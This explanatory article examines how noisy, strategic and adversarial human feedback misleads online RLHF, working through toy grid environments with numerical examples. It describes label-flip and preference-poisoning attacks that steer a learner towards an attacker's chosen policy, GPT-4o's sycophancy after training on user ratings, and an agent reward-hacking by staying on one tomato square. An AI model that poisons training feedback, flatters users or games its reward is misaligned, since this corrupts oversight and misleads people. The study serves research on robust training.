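# How false and noisy feedback misleads online RLHF: evidence from toy environments

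## Online RLHF and the ways its feedback can go wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a computer system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning improves a system by trial and error against a numerical score, and a programmer has to write the rule that produces the score. For many tasks, such as giving a helpful answer or scrambling an egg well, nobody knows how to write that rule. People can still compare two attempts and choose the better one, and RLHF uses those choices for training. The idea goes back to work on "preference-based" reinforcement learning around 2011. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) scaled it up to video games and simulated robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, and developers of large language models later adopted it as a standard step in training.

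In online RLHF, people judge the system's behaviour during training, and its current behaviour determines what they judge next. A false judgement can therefore do damage in two ways, by teaching the system something untrue and by changing which questions people answer afterwards.

### An agent that never sees its reward

Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, built a grid of squares to study what happens when somebody tampers with the feedback. The agent, the program that learns, starts in the centre and at each step can move up, right, down or left, or stay put. Each move has a value that the agent never sees, such as 0.8 for moving right and 0.2 for moving down. Instead, a person (or a simulation of one) tells the agent which of two moves was better.

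*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) formally defines the general reinforcement learning terms used here. The state is the agent's situation, which on the grid is the square it occupies. An action is one of the five moves. A policy is the rule that selects an action in each state, possibly at random, such as moving right nine times in ten. A trajectory is one run of states and actions. People compare single moves on the grid, so each trajectory is one step long. The reward function assigns a number to every action in every state, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward.

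In RLHF, the learner cannot observe the reward function. Researchers assume that the person giving feedback answers as if their judgements were based on numerical rewards, and the learner estimates those rewards from the answers. This estimate is called the reward model.

Getting from answers to numbers takes an assumption about how rewards produce answers. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons:

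P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the rewards of the two behaviours. Moving right earns 0.8 and moving down earns 0.2, so the probability of preferring right is 1/(1 + exp(−0.6)), or about 64.6%. An honest person who fits the model therefore picks the much worse move in more than a third of these comparisons. Moving up earns 0.7, and right is preferred to it only 52.5% of the time. With single-move rewards between 0 and 1, the better move is preferred at most 73.1% of the time.

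The formula depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 5 to every reward would not change the answers. This means the absolute level of reward can't be learned from comparisons, which does no harm when the task is to choose between moves.

The learner uses the formula in reverse to find the rewards that make the observed answers most probable. Suppose right wins 646 of 1,000 comparisons against down. The best-fitting gap is ln(646/354), or about 0.60, which matches the true gap. Now suppose someone changes 150 of right's wins to losses before the learner receives them. The count becomes 496 to 504, the fitted gap drops just below zero, and down looks marginally better than right. Falsifying 15% of the answers was enough to reverse the order of the best and worst moves on the grid because the true gap was small.

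### Offline and online training

*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 survey, divides RLHF into offline and online settings. In offline RLHF, the learner works from a fixed set of human comparisons collected beforehand. In online RLHF, the learner can keep collecting comparisons, choosing them based on what it has learned so far.

The 2017 system was online, meaning that three processes ran at the same time. The policy acted in the game and learned to maximise the reward model's predictions, the system chose pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, for a person to compare, and the reward model trained on the growing set of answers. Christiano and colleagues also tried an offline version, which gathered every comparison at the start of training, and it did badly. In Pong it sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to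 score, which led to endless rallies. The early comparisons had shown people only the clumsy play of an untrained agent, so the reward model captured only part of what mattered, and the agent then optimised that part.

Online collection can also save a great deal of human effort. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compared several schedules for collecting feedback at Google DeepMind, using a language model with nine billion parameters. The offline version collected all its comparisons on responses from the starting model. The online version updated the reward model and the policy after every batch of 64 prompts, and its best variant also requested comparisons between the pairs of responses on which the reward model was least certain. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, that variant matched the offline version trained on 200,000. A larger model took the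 place of human raters, and its answers followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, as the reward model assumes. The tenfold reduction was therefore measured without careless or dishonest raters.

Online training gets this efficiency from a feedback loop that can also carry errors forward. The reward model shapes the policy, the policy determines what people compare next, and those comparisons update the reward model. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) describes how features with overestimated rewards become more common in the feedback while features with underestimated rewards disappear from it, and how further feedback can do little to correct the error once the policy stops producing varied behaviour.

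Suppose the learner in the grid starts with ten comparisons of right against down. By bad luck alone, down wins six or more of them about one time in ten. A learner that simply follows its estimates then stops moving right, so it gets no more comparisons involving right, and the mistake remains however truthful the later answers are. Overrating an action tends to correct itself. If the learner overrates left (true value 0.3), the agent goes left often, and the new comparisons lower the estimate.

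For this reason, online methods add exploration, meaning they deliberately try actions whose value is still uncertain. Exploration corrects errors caused by bad luck but not those caused by persistent false answers, because each new trial of the action brings more false answers.

Offline training has no such loop, but it depends on what its dataset contains. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, point out that if no good dataset is available, collecting one means solving an exploration problem at least as hard as reinforcement learning itself.

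### How language models learn from comparisons

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the trajectory is the complete response. Raters compare two responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model to their choices with the Bradley-Terry formula. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to maximise

expected reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

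where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's probabilities have drifted from those of the starting model, and β sets the price of drifting. The penalty keeps the model near the kind of text that raters actually saw, where the reward model is most trustworthy. Without it, as Casper and colleagues note, language models often learn to produce nonsense that scores well.

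Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. It replaces each response's reward in the Bradley-Terry formula with β × log(trained probability / starting probability), then adjusts the language model so that the formula fits the raters' choices. The more training raises a response's probability relative to its starting value, the higher its implied reward.

Developers repeat this cycle. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) introduced "iterated online RLHF", which mixes comparisons of the latest model's responses with older data and trains new reward models and policies on the mixture. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), developers typically ran such cycles about once a week. This is online training in batches, with the same loop as training that updates after every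 move.

### Three sources of trouble

Raters make unintentional errors because they get tired, misread, and hurry, since companies often pay them by the item. In studies collected by Casper and colleagues, two annotators, or annotators and researchers, agreed 63% to 77% of the time. Part of the disagreement is randomness that the Bradley-Terry model already allows for, which shrinks as the gap in quality widens. Errors from carelessness may not shrink, because a distracted rater can pick the wrong side of an easy comparison. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. On the grid, that assumption lowers right's win rate against down from 64.6% to 63.1% and caps the win rate in any comparison at 95%.

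Other innocent errors are all biased in the same direction, so averaging does not remove them. In one experiment that Casper and colleagues cite, people judged a simulated robotic hand from flat images. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object instead of reaching for the object, because the raters could not tell the difference.

Feedback can go wrong because someone deliberately changes it. The attacker studied by Yang and colleagues intercepts each comparison a person sends to the learner and decides what to pass on. The attacker tries to make the learner adopt a particular policy, such as always moving down, while changing few answers. Raters can also distort the feedback themselves. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who misreport their preferences to pull the policy towards their own taste.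 It proves that with existing algorithms a single such rater can push the result arbitrarily far from what serves the group as a whole.

Random noise comes from slips and a shortage of expert raters, while an attacker changes the raters' answers that matter most, so *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) treats the two separately. How the attacker picks those answers depends on the training regime. For DPO on a fixed dataset, with a simple class of policies, *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proved that flipping one answer shifts the training gradient (the direction in which training adjusts the policy) by a fixed amount, whatever the current policy. An attacker can therefore calculate the combined effect of many flips before training begins. In online RLHF, most of the comparisons do not exist yet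 when the attack starts, so the attacker has to respond to them as they come, but each successful change also influences what people compare afterwards.

**A learner whose own outputs skew the answers.** Feedback can mislead the learner even if every answer is true. Suppose that the agent on the grid, because of a quirk in its starting policy, sounds a horn only when it moves right. People prefer the moves to the right, but the record shows only that the moves with a horn won. A reward model fitted to that record can end up rewarding the horn. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) traces this to two features of RLHF: the comparisons consist of the learner's own outputs, and they show which output is better but not why. In the paper's language-model version, good responses are paired with an irrelevant keyword, and training reinforces both.

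Sincere approval can also mislead training outside the laboratory. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. The update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* lists among several changes that may together have tipped the model towards flattery. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The case falls between human error and skewed outputs, because users did like those answers in the moment and there was no attacker. OpenAI's explanation is tentative and does not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

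### Why researchers use toy environments

On the grid, the researcher who wrote the reward table can work out the best policy, compare the reward model with the true rewards entry by entry, count the false answers exactly, and measure regret, the total reward the learner lost during training compared with the best policy. Developers of language models have no such table. As Casper and colleagues explain, they usually judge a reward model indirectly, by training a policy on it and asking people to evaluate the results. Human approval then serves as both the training signal and the test, so raters who mistook a confident tone for accuracy during training will probably make the same mistake when they evaluate the model.

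Some settings fall in between. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) used the games' built-in scores to evaluate agents objectively and to generate simulated preferences. For language models, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) uses a much larger "gold" reward model in place of human raters.

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues ran the same tasks with feedback from real people and with simulated feedback based on the true reward. On most of the Atari games, human feedback worked about as well as simulated feedback or slightly worse, and often no better than simulated feedback with 40% fewer comparisons. In Qbert, the agent that learned from people never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. On a simulated walking robot called Ant, human feedback worked better than simulated feedback,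 apparently because people were instructed to prefer a robot that stood upright. Simulated feedback can therefore make a method look better or worse than it is, and this uncertainty also applies to grid experiments that use it.

Toy environments also differ from language models in size. On a small grid, the learner can keep a separate estimate for each move in each square, so a false answer about moving right from one corner mostly damages that one estimate. A language model's reward model uses the same parameters to score every response, so a false answer about one response changes the scores of others that no rater has seen. This sharing might dilute a few bad answers among many good ones, or it might spread their effect to responses nobody thinks to check. Grid experiments cannot show which happens, because the learner's estimates share almost nothing.

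## Choosing the feedback model: one comparison or many

A study of false feedback must first define honest feedback precisely. The researcher has to decide which behaviours the simulated person compares, how much behaviour each comparison covers, and whether the learner may ask the same question again. The last choice matters most for false answers, because a learner with a thousand answers to one question can take the majority and override a few false ones, which is impossible with a single answer.

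### Two free choices or a fixed reference

In a dueling bandit, studied since 2009, the learner picks two options in each round and a person picks the better one. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) uses a version in which the learner sees some context before it picks, much as a language model sees a prompt. The link function, which turns a gap in reward into a probability of being preferred, is usually the logistic curve of the Bradley-Terry model. For tasks with several steps, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the corresponding protocol, in which the learner chooses two policies in each round, runs each once, and gets one comparison of the two trajectories.

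Regret in a dueling bandit includes the regret from both choices. On the grid from the previous section, where moving right earns 0.8, up 0.7 and down 0.2, a round that compares right with up adds 0.1 to the regret, and a round that compares right with down adds 0.6. A learner that has settled on right compares right with itself, which adds no regret and gives no information.

The alternative is to compare every new trajectory with one fixed reference trajectory. The learner runs one new trajectory at a time, and regret counts only that trajectory. On their grid, Yang and colleagues used the move down from the centre square as the reference. The learner needs to track only one number for each option, its win rate against the reference. But it then ranks two good options indirectly, through a reference that may be much worse than either, and this takes more answers than comparing them directly.

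Take right and up. Against the reference of 0.2, people prefer right 64.6% of the time and up 62.2% of the time. If the learner measures each rate on n comparisons, the standard error of the difference is

√((0.646 × 0.354 + 0.622 × 0.378) / n) ≈ 0.681 / √n

The true difference between up and right is 0.0232. With about 3,300 answers per move, or 6,600 in total, this equals 1.96 standard errors, the conventional threshold for 95% confidence. Even then, up would score higher than right by chance about one time in forty, and the measured gap would pass the threshold only half the time. Passing it four times in five takes about twice as many answers.

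When right is compared directly with up, it wins 52.5% of the time, and about 1,540 answers are enough to put that rate 1.96 standard errors above 50%. Using the fixed reference needs more than four times as many answers for this pair.

A learner that only compares options with a fixed reference also can't detect cyclic preferences, where someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, because it never sees those options compared with each other. Wang and colleagues cite experiments from 1969 in which people had such preferences. No reward function can explain them, so for this case Wang and colleagues drop the reward function and look for a von Neumann winner, a randomised policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy.

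### Single moves or whole runs

People can compare single state-action pairs, such as two moves on the grid, or whole trajectories. Wang and colleagues' theory covers both, since it can treat a single move as an incomplete trajectory. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms need a reward after every step, and comparisons of single moves can provide one. Comparing two five-move runs gives only one judgement about all five moves, so the learner has to work out which move deserved the credit. For both kinds of comparison, Wang and colleagues allow only behaviours that the agent has produced, because people may be unable to judge artificial ones.

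Long runs also make win rates harder to tell apart, because their total rewards can differ widely and the logistic curve flattens as the gap grows. Suppose people compared five-move runs on the grid. Five moves right earn 4.0, and four moves right plus one move up earn 3.9. Against a reference of five moves down, which earns 1.0, the two runs win 95.3% and 94.8% of the time. Telling those rates apart to the same standard takes about 16,300 comparisons of each run. Against a reference of five moves up, which earns 3.5, the runs win 62.2% and 59.9% of the time, and about 3,200 comparisons of each are enough. A fixed reference therefore works better when it is about as good as the behaviours being ranked.

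The theory measures this problem with α, the smallest slope of the link function over the range of possible gaps, and the number of comparisons it calls for grows with 1/α². For single moves with rewards between 0 and 1, the logistic curve has α ≈ 0.197. For five-step runs, whose totals can differ by as much as 5, α falls to about 0.0066, which multiplies the number of comparisons by almost 900, all else equal. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that α can shrink exponentially with episode length, and they conjecture that a local measure of the slope could replace this worst case.

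### Asking many times: the Preference-to-Reward interface

Wang and colleagues' Preference-to-Reward interface (P2R) connects an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to the people who give feedback. The algorithm queries P2R for a trajectory's reward, as if it were training on a normal task, and P2R returns a number, requesting human feedback only when necessary.

Before training starts, P2R holds a set of every reward function that the researcher considers possible, and it runs a random policy once to obtain the reference trajectory. Each time the algorithm asks about a trajectory, P2R goes through these steps:

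1. It looks for a stored estimate. If it has already estimated this trajectory, it returns the same number again.
2. It checks whether the remaining reward functions agree. For each one it computes the trajectory's reward minus the reference's reward. If the largest and smallest results differ by less than 2ε₀, where ε₀ is a tolerance set in advance, it returns any one of them and stores it.
3. If they disagree, it asks people to compare the trajectory with the reference m times and averages the answers into a win rate.
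4. It inverts the link function, which means finding the gap in reward that would produce this win rate. It searches only the range of gaps that are possible in the task.
5. It stores the gap and shrinks the set. Every reward function whose squared errors on all the measured gaps add up to more than ε₀²/4 drops out. Then it returns the gap.

Suppose the agent moves right from the centre for the first time. P2R has no stored estimate for this move, and its set still contains reward functions that give right a much higher reward than down and others that give it a much lower one, so it requests comparisons. With the 646 wins in 1,000 from the earlier example, the algorithm receives a reward of about 0.60. The true reward is 0.8, and the estimate is lower because P2R measures rewards relative to the reference. This lowers the reward for every move by 0.2 and the total for every five-step episode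 by 1.0, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. The same shift could change the best policy in a task where the agent decides how long an episode lasts, because it changes the value of continuing.

The number of queries P2R makes depends on what the researcher assumes about the reward. The grid has 121 squares and five moves, which makes 605 combinations. If the set of candidate reward functions contains every possible table of 605 rewards, a measurement in one square gives no information about the others, and P2R has to query each combination that the agent tries. If the researcher assumes that reward depends only on the direction of the move, the candidates that fit the measurements agree everywhere once P2R has measured each direction, and it stops querying.

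Wang and colleagues prove a guarantee for any reinforcement learning algorithm that tolerates small errors in its rewards. Say that an algorithm still finds a policy within ε of the best when every reward is off by up to g(ε). Combined with P2R, it finds such a policy from comparisons, in the same number of episodes as it would need with true rewards. The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ, where δ is a failure rate that the researcher chooses. The total number of comparisons is at most of the order of

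d² / (α² g(ε)²)

apart from logarithmic factors. Here d is the eluder dimension, which roughly counts how many times a new trajectory can still surprise a learner that has seen the earlier ones. For a table of rewards, d is about the number of entries. The length of training does not appear in the formula. If the learner asked people about every sample instead, their workload would grow with training, and training would have to stop and wait for them at every iteration.

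Yang and colleagues prove that m = 256 d ln(4d/δ) / (ε₀²α²) comparisons per trajectory are enough for the guarantee in their version of the interface, which reduces to P2R when nobody tampers with the answers. For their grid, d = 605, δ = 0.01, ε₀ = 0.0025 and α = 0.196, which gives m ≈ 8 trillion. If P2R queries all 605 combinations, the total is nearly 5 quadrillion.

An ordinary confidence interval would need about three million answers to estimate one gap to within 0.0025, whereas the proof requires 8 trillion, more than two million times as many. Part of the difference comes from step 5, which limits the sum of the errors over all 605 gaps and so allows each gap an error of only about 0.00005. The rest comes from requiring all the estimates to be accurate at once and from the proof's worst-case constants. A computer can simulate 8 trillion answers by drawing the number of wins from a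 binomial distribution. At that number, the randomness of honest answers has almost no effect on the estimates, so an experiment at this setting reveals little about how a learner copes with noise and false answers together. Anyone judging a study that uses P2R should check the value of m first.

Repetition also assumes that the m answers are independent, which is true of simulated people but not real ones. A person who sees the same two clips a thousand times will probably repeat the first answer. Wang and colleagues similarly doubt that one evaluator ranking many copies of the same two items at once would judge each copy independently. A study with real people would need m different raters, and its average would then mix their tastes with their mistakes.

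P2R is unreliable when m = 1, because one answer gives a win rate of either 0% or 100%. On single moves, the inversion turns these into −1 and +1, the ends of the allowed range. For the move right, the best on the grid, P2R would record +1 with probability 64.6% and −1 with probability 35.4%. It stores the score and doesn't ask again, so even without an attacker, a mistaken −1 would last for the rest of training.

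### Why honest answers need some randomness

Step 4 of P2R works only if the researcher knows the link function and the function has a positive slope over the whole range of possible gaps. Wang and colleagues use two small counterexamples to show what happens when either condition fails.

The counterexample for an unknown link function has three possible endings: good, middling and bad. People prefer good to middling 70% of the time, middling to bad 80% of the time, and good to bad 90.3% of the time. The logistic curve fits these rates with rewards of 0.847 for good, 0 for middling and −1.386 for bad. A different curve, which rises with slope 1 up to a reward gap of 0.3 and then about half as steeply, fits them just as well with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3.

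Now the agent has to choose between a certain middling ending and a gamble with a 61% chance of good and a 39% chance of bad. Under the logistic rewards the gamble is worth 0.61 × 0.847 − 0.39 × 1.386 ≈ −0.024, so the agent should take the certain ending. Under the other rewards it is worth 0.61 × 0.2 − 0.39 × 0.3 = 0.005, so the agent should gamble. More comparisons of the endings can't settle the matter, because both explanations predict the same answers. (The paper prints the two chances the other way round. With 39% for good and 61% for bad, both sets of rewards favour the certain ending, so the example needs them swapped.)

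The two curves lead to different choices only when the chance of the good ending lies between 60% and about 62%. For link functions this similar, guessing the wrong one matters only when the options are nearly tied.

Noiseless answers do far more harm. Suppose people always pick the better of two endings, so they prefer good to middling and middling to bad. Rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1 for good, middling and bad fit these answers, and so do rewards of 1, 0 and −0.5. A gamble with even chances of good and bad is worth −0.25 under the first set and 0.25 under the second, so the agent can't tell whether the gamble is better than the middling ending, which is worth 0. The same problem arises for any other odds, because the answers give only the order of the endings, and the agent needs to know how much better good is than middling.

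How often people pick the worse option shows how large the difference in reward is. If they pick it 30% of the time, the gap is small, and if they pick it 1% of the time, the gap is large. More generally, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that comparisons with Boltzmann noise, the kind in the Bradley-Terry model, reveal the size of differences in reward, while noiseless comparisons reveal only their order. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that in some environments no model of preferences can recover an equivalent reward function from noiseless comparisons of summed reward. Noiseless comparisons do not have this problem if people compare behaviours by regret instead.

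Randomness helps only when its form is known and there isn't too much of it. Someone who answers by tossing a coin has a flat link function and reveals nothing. The requirement that α be greater than zero rules out both this person and someone who never errs. The learner infers the size of each gap from how often people pick the worse option, so careless mistakes beyond the noise assumed by the link function make the gaps look smaller than they are.

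*Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) learns without knowing the link function. The algorithm nudges the current policy's parameters in a random direction, runs the old and the nudged policy, and asks which did better. It then takes a majority vote over the answers and moves the parameters in the winning direction. This requires only the sign of the difference between the two policies, which any increasing, symmetric link function preserves on average if each comparison covers a large enough batch of runs. The batches also avoid the gamble above, since the person compares average results instead of single endings. Zhang and Ying concede that people may be bad at averaging many runs in their heads. The guarantee is also weaker than P2R's. The algorithm approaches a policy that small changes no longer improve, which may not be the best one, and its accuracy is limited by the smallest difference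 that people can detect.

The researchers tested Sign-SZPO on two simulated robots, with one pair of runs and one answer per update. When the simulated answers followed the logistic curve, a rival method that uses the link function to estimate sizes scored slightly higher. They then generated the answers from a straight-line link function while the rival still assumed the logistic curve. On HalfCheetah, the rival's return fell from 1,734 to 1,346 and Sign-SZPO's from 1,589 to 1,542. On Hopper, the rival's return fell by about 250 points and Sign-SZPO's by about 50.

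This kind of mismatch test is easy to add to a toy study, but the grid of Yang and colleagues would not reveal a problem. Moving right is best in every square and never reduces the agent's later reward, so a learner that only ranks the moves correctly still finds the best policy. A test of the link function needs an environment with gambles, or one where the agent gives up a little reward now to earn more later.

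### One comparison per episode

Wang and colleagues also describe an algorithm, P-OMLE, that uses one comparison per round, again between a new trajectory and a fixed one. It keeps every combination of reward function and environment model that makes all the answers so far reasonably likely, rather than estimating a win rate for any particular trajectory. It then follows the policy that looks best under the most favourable combination. The number of comparisons it needs grows in proportion to d, compared with d³ for P2R paired with the corresponding base algorithm.

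In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Ni and Lai (2026) collect one comparison per episode. The agent runs one trajectory, and one person compares it with a reference that stays the same throughout training. An attacker sees the true answer and may flip it, up to C times across all episodes, and the learner sees only the answer the attacker passes on. If the agent produces the same trajectory again, it gets a new answer, but this takes another episode and adds more regret if the trajectory is poor.

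The learner makes up for the lack of repetition by assuming that different trajectories have something in common. Each step of a trajectory has a list of known features, and the reward is a weighted sum of those features with unknown weights θ. The probability that a person prefers trajectory τ to the reference is

σ(θ · z(τ))

where σ is the link function and z(τ) is the trajectory's total features minus the reference's. After every episode the learner fits θ to all the answers so far. With the logistic link function this is an ordinary logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. The learner then draws a region of plausible weights around the estimate and plans as if the most favourable weights in that region were true. (Ni and Lai add a scheme that gives less weight to answers about poorly explored features, which limits the damage from flips. They also optimise the average of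 the worst outcomes instead of the average of all outcomes, though ordinary expected reward is a special case.)

On the grid, the features could count how often the agent moves in each direction. A comparison that involves moving right in one corner would then also inform the learner about moving right everywhere else, so the 3,300 comparisons of right could be spread over the 121 squares, with about 27 in each. If the learner keeps a separate estimate for each of the 605 combinations, the same precision takes 605 × 3,300, or about two million comparisons. Ni and Lai's own experiments use two reward features and run for 6,000 episodes, so the learner sees 6,000 answers.

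A learner can also pool answers without features, by comparing each response with many others. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) analyzes a method that compares every pair in a set of responses once and scores each response by its share of wins. With 101 responses, this takes 5,050 comparisons and gives each response 100 answers. The paper proves that, under Bradley-Terry noise, the expected gap between the chosen response and the best one in the set shrinks to zero as the set grows. A fixed reference rules out this kind of pooling because every trajectory is compared only with that reference.

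A learner that can't repeat a question loses its most direct check on a suspicious answer. Honest people often pick the worse move, so a single flipped answer looks the same as an honest one. Repeated answers can expose tampering. On the grid, honest win rates for single moves must lie between 26.9% and 73.1%, so a rate of 10% over thousands of answers would mean that something had gone wrong. P2R does not use this evidence, and instead returns the closest allowed gap, −1, and continues.

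The meaning of the flip budget C also depends on the feedback model. In the repeated setting of Yang and colleagues, C limits the flips for each trajectory, and the learner can dilute them by raising m. In Ni and Lai's setting, C limits the flips over all of training, and the attacker can use them all on the few comparisons that matter most. The same value of C can therefore describe attacks of very different strength.

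Pooling can bias the estimates if the features leave out something that affects reward. If moving right earns 0.8 in most squares and 0.1 beside a wall, a learner whose features record only the direction will learn one value for both. More answers make it more confident in that value without making it more accurate. Pooling also spreads the effect of a flipped answer, because the learner applies the distorted weight to every trajectory that shares the feature. Ni and Lai's guarantee assumes known features and a correct linear form, both of which a researcher can arrange in a toy environment.

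Nobody has such a list of features for a language model, yet *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that large-scale RLHF typically compares each pair of responses only once, which makes it hard to tell a strong preference from a weak one. A model fitted to one answer per pair without any constraint would push the estimated gaps towards infinity, because a single win is most probable when the model predicts it with certainty. Neural networks avoid this partly because they give similar scores to similar responses, which pools information across comparisons through learned features.

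The experiments in *ResponseRank* give a rough idea of how much it helps to have several people compare the same pair. A reward model that also learned from how far annotators agreed on each pair scored 3 percentage points higher on a standard benchmark than one trained on the choices alone. It matched the ordinary model's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. But measuring agreement requires several judgments per pair, so the saving in human answers may be smaller or nil. When annotators instead rated their own preference as slight or clear, the gain was 0.6 points and not statistically significant.

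## Building a small environment and running it without an attacker

Yang and colleagues built an 11-by-11 grid in which each episode starts at the centre and lasts five steps. The average rewards are 0.8 for moving right, 0.7 for up, 0.5 for staying put, 0.3 for left and 0.2 for down. An action works as intended with probability 0.9. Otherwise the agent takes one of the five actions with equal probability, so the intended result happens 92% of the time. Simulated people compare single moves with a reference, the move down from the centre.

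Reward depends only on the action, so a slip changes the agent's position but not its reward, and no square is better than another. The grid is equivalent to 121 copies of the same five-way choice, and the best policy is to move right in every square. The learner isn't told this, so it has to learn the best action separately in each square.

The agent never uses most of the copies. It is at most four steps from the centre when it makes its fifth and last move, and only 41 squares are that close. P2R, the interface that turns comparisons into rewards, can therefore receive queries about at most 205 combinations of square and action, although Yang and colleagues used all 605 to calculate how many answers it should request. Anyone adapting the grid should lengthen the episodes or use fewer squares.

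With such a simple design, the best policy is obvious and any other behaviour stands out, but the agent never has to plan ahead. *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2025) uses a harder test, RiverSwim, a chain of five states in which the agent can swim against a current or turn back. The best policy is to keep swimming to the other side, but in the first state swimming is worth only about 0.1 more than turning back, while total rewards are on the order of 10. The paper also uses random environments with three states and three actions, generating new rewards and transition probabilities for each of ten runs so that the results don't depend on one convenient layout.

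### A learner that acts on the highest plausible value

Yang and colleagues chose UCBVI-BF, a reinforcement learning algorithm from *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017), to learn from the rewards that P2R supplies. UCBVI stands for "upper confidence bound value iteration", and BF for Bernstein and Freedman, whose inequalities bound the error of an estimate. The algorithm estimates each action's value as the highest that the data still allow, then takes the action with the highest estimate. The agent loses nothing if that action is good, and the new data lower the estimate if it is bad.

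Before each episode, the algorithm goes through these steps:

1. It counts how often each action in each square has led to each next square, and uses these frequencies as its estimates of the transition probabilities.
2. Starting from the last step of the episode and working backwards, it values each action in each square by adding its reward, the expected value of the next square, and a bonus for uncertainty.
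3. It caps this value at the length of the episode, which is 5 on the grid, and at the value from the previous episode, so values can only fall. An action that the agent has never tried in a square gets the maximum.
4. In each square the agent reaches, it takes the action with the highest value.

The bonus shrinks as the number of tries, n, increases. One part of it depends on how much the value of the next square varies, and another part is a safety margin for error in estimating that variation. With the constants from Azar and colleagues, the safety margin on a grid of this size is about 14/√n throughout the run. It stays above 0.1, the difference in reward between right and up, until the agent has moved up about 20,000 times from the same square. The agent therefore keeps making some worse moves long after its estimates have become accurate.

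Azar and colleagues prove that regret, apart from logarithmic factors, grows no faster than √(HSAT), where H is the episode length, S the number of states, A the number of actions and T the total number of steps. No algorithm can do better than this in general, but the result requires T to be at least H³S³A. That is about 1.1 billion steps for the grid, and Yang and colleagues report results for only 25 million. The full bound also covers shorter runs, but for their settings I calculate that it is about 4.5 trillion, while an agent that always moved down would have a regret of only 15 million. The bound is therefore too loose to show whether the learner works here, so an experiment is needed.

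The constants also affect the results. Drago and colleagues cut UCBVI-BF's regret by a factor of 1.87 just by deriving a smaller bonus. They also tested MVP, whose guarantee holds for runs of any length, and it did much worse than both versions of UCBVI-BF because its constants are so large. Comparisons of an attacked learner with a clean one, or a defended learner with an undefended one, should use the same bonus for both, because a difference in the bonus could be mistaken for an effect of the attack or defence.

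### The clean runs on the grid

Wang and colleagues proved that P2R works but didn't simulate it, so Yang and colleagues tested it before attacking it. They ran UCBVI-BF without an attacker, both with P2R on simulated comparisons and directly on the rewards, and averaged the results of five independent runs. The learner found the best policy in both cases. With comparisons, the agent moved right in 24,429,805 of 25 million moves, or 97.72%. They don't report this count for rewards, so we don't know how much worse the learner does with comparisons. The difference is probably small, because averaging trillions of answers per move makes P2R's rewards almost exact.

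The other 570,195 moves are probably mostly exploration. Without the clean run, a reader might attribute them to the attacker. The baseline for an attacked run on this grid is 97.72%, since even an undisturbed learner doesn't reach 100%. The run on rewards helps locate a failure. If the learner fails on rewards too, the fault is in its exploration or its code, and if it fails only on comparisons, the fault is in the feedback or how the learner uses it.

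### A learner that fails with nobody attacking it

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) tests online RLHF in a small simulated garden adapted from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). The agent has 100 steps to water nine tomatoes by walking onto their squares. The true reward counts only the first visit to each tomato, so the best policy visits all nine. The garden also has a sprinkler square that makes the tomatoes look watered when they aren't.

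The online RLHF learner followed the method of Christiano and colleagues and used an ensemble of five neural networks as its reward model. In each round, it requested 361 comparisons of complete 100-step runs, choosing the pairs on which the five networks disagreed most. It then retrained the networks on all the answers so far and trained a new policy on their predictions. The simulated answers followed the Bradley-Terry model with the true reward, so the only errors were the random ones that the learner's model assumes.

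Performance rose and fell from round to round. After about 1,800 comparisons, or five rounds, the agent stayed on a single tomato square. In every comparison the learner had seen, the run with more visits to tomato squares won. Those results fit a reward for each new tomato, but they also fit a reward for every step on a tomato square. The networks learned the second reward, so an agent that stays on one tomato can earn reward at nearly every step, while the true reward function gives it a reward only once.

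Further comparisons can expose this mistake because they include runs in which the agent stays put. But the next reward model can contain a different mistake. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the oscillation to the fact that a small change in the reward function can cause a large change in the policy. A researcher who attacked this learner and looked only at the fifth round might have blamed the attack for a failure that happens without it, while stopping at a good round would have hidden the problem.

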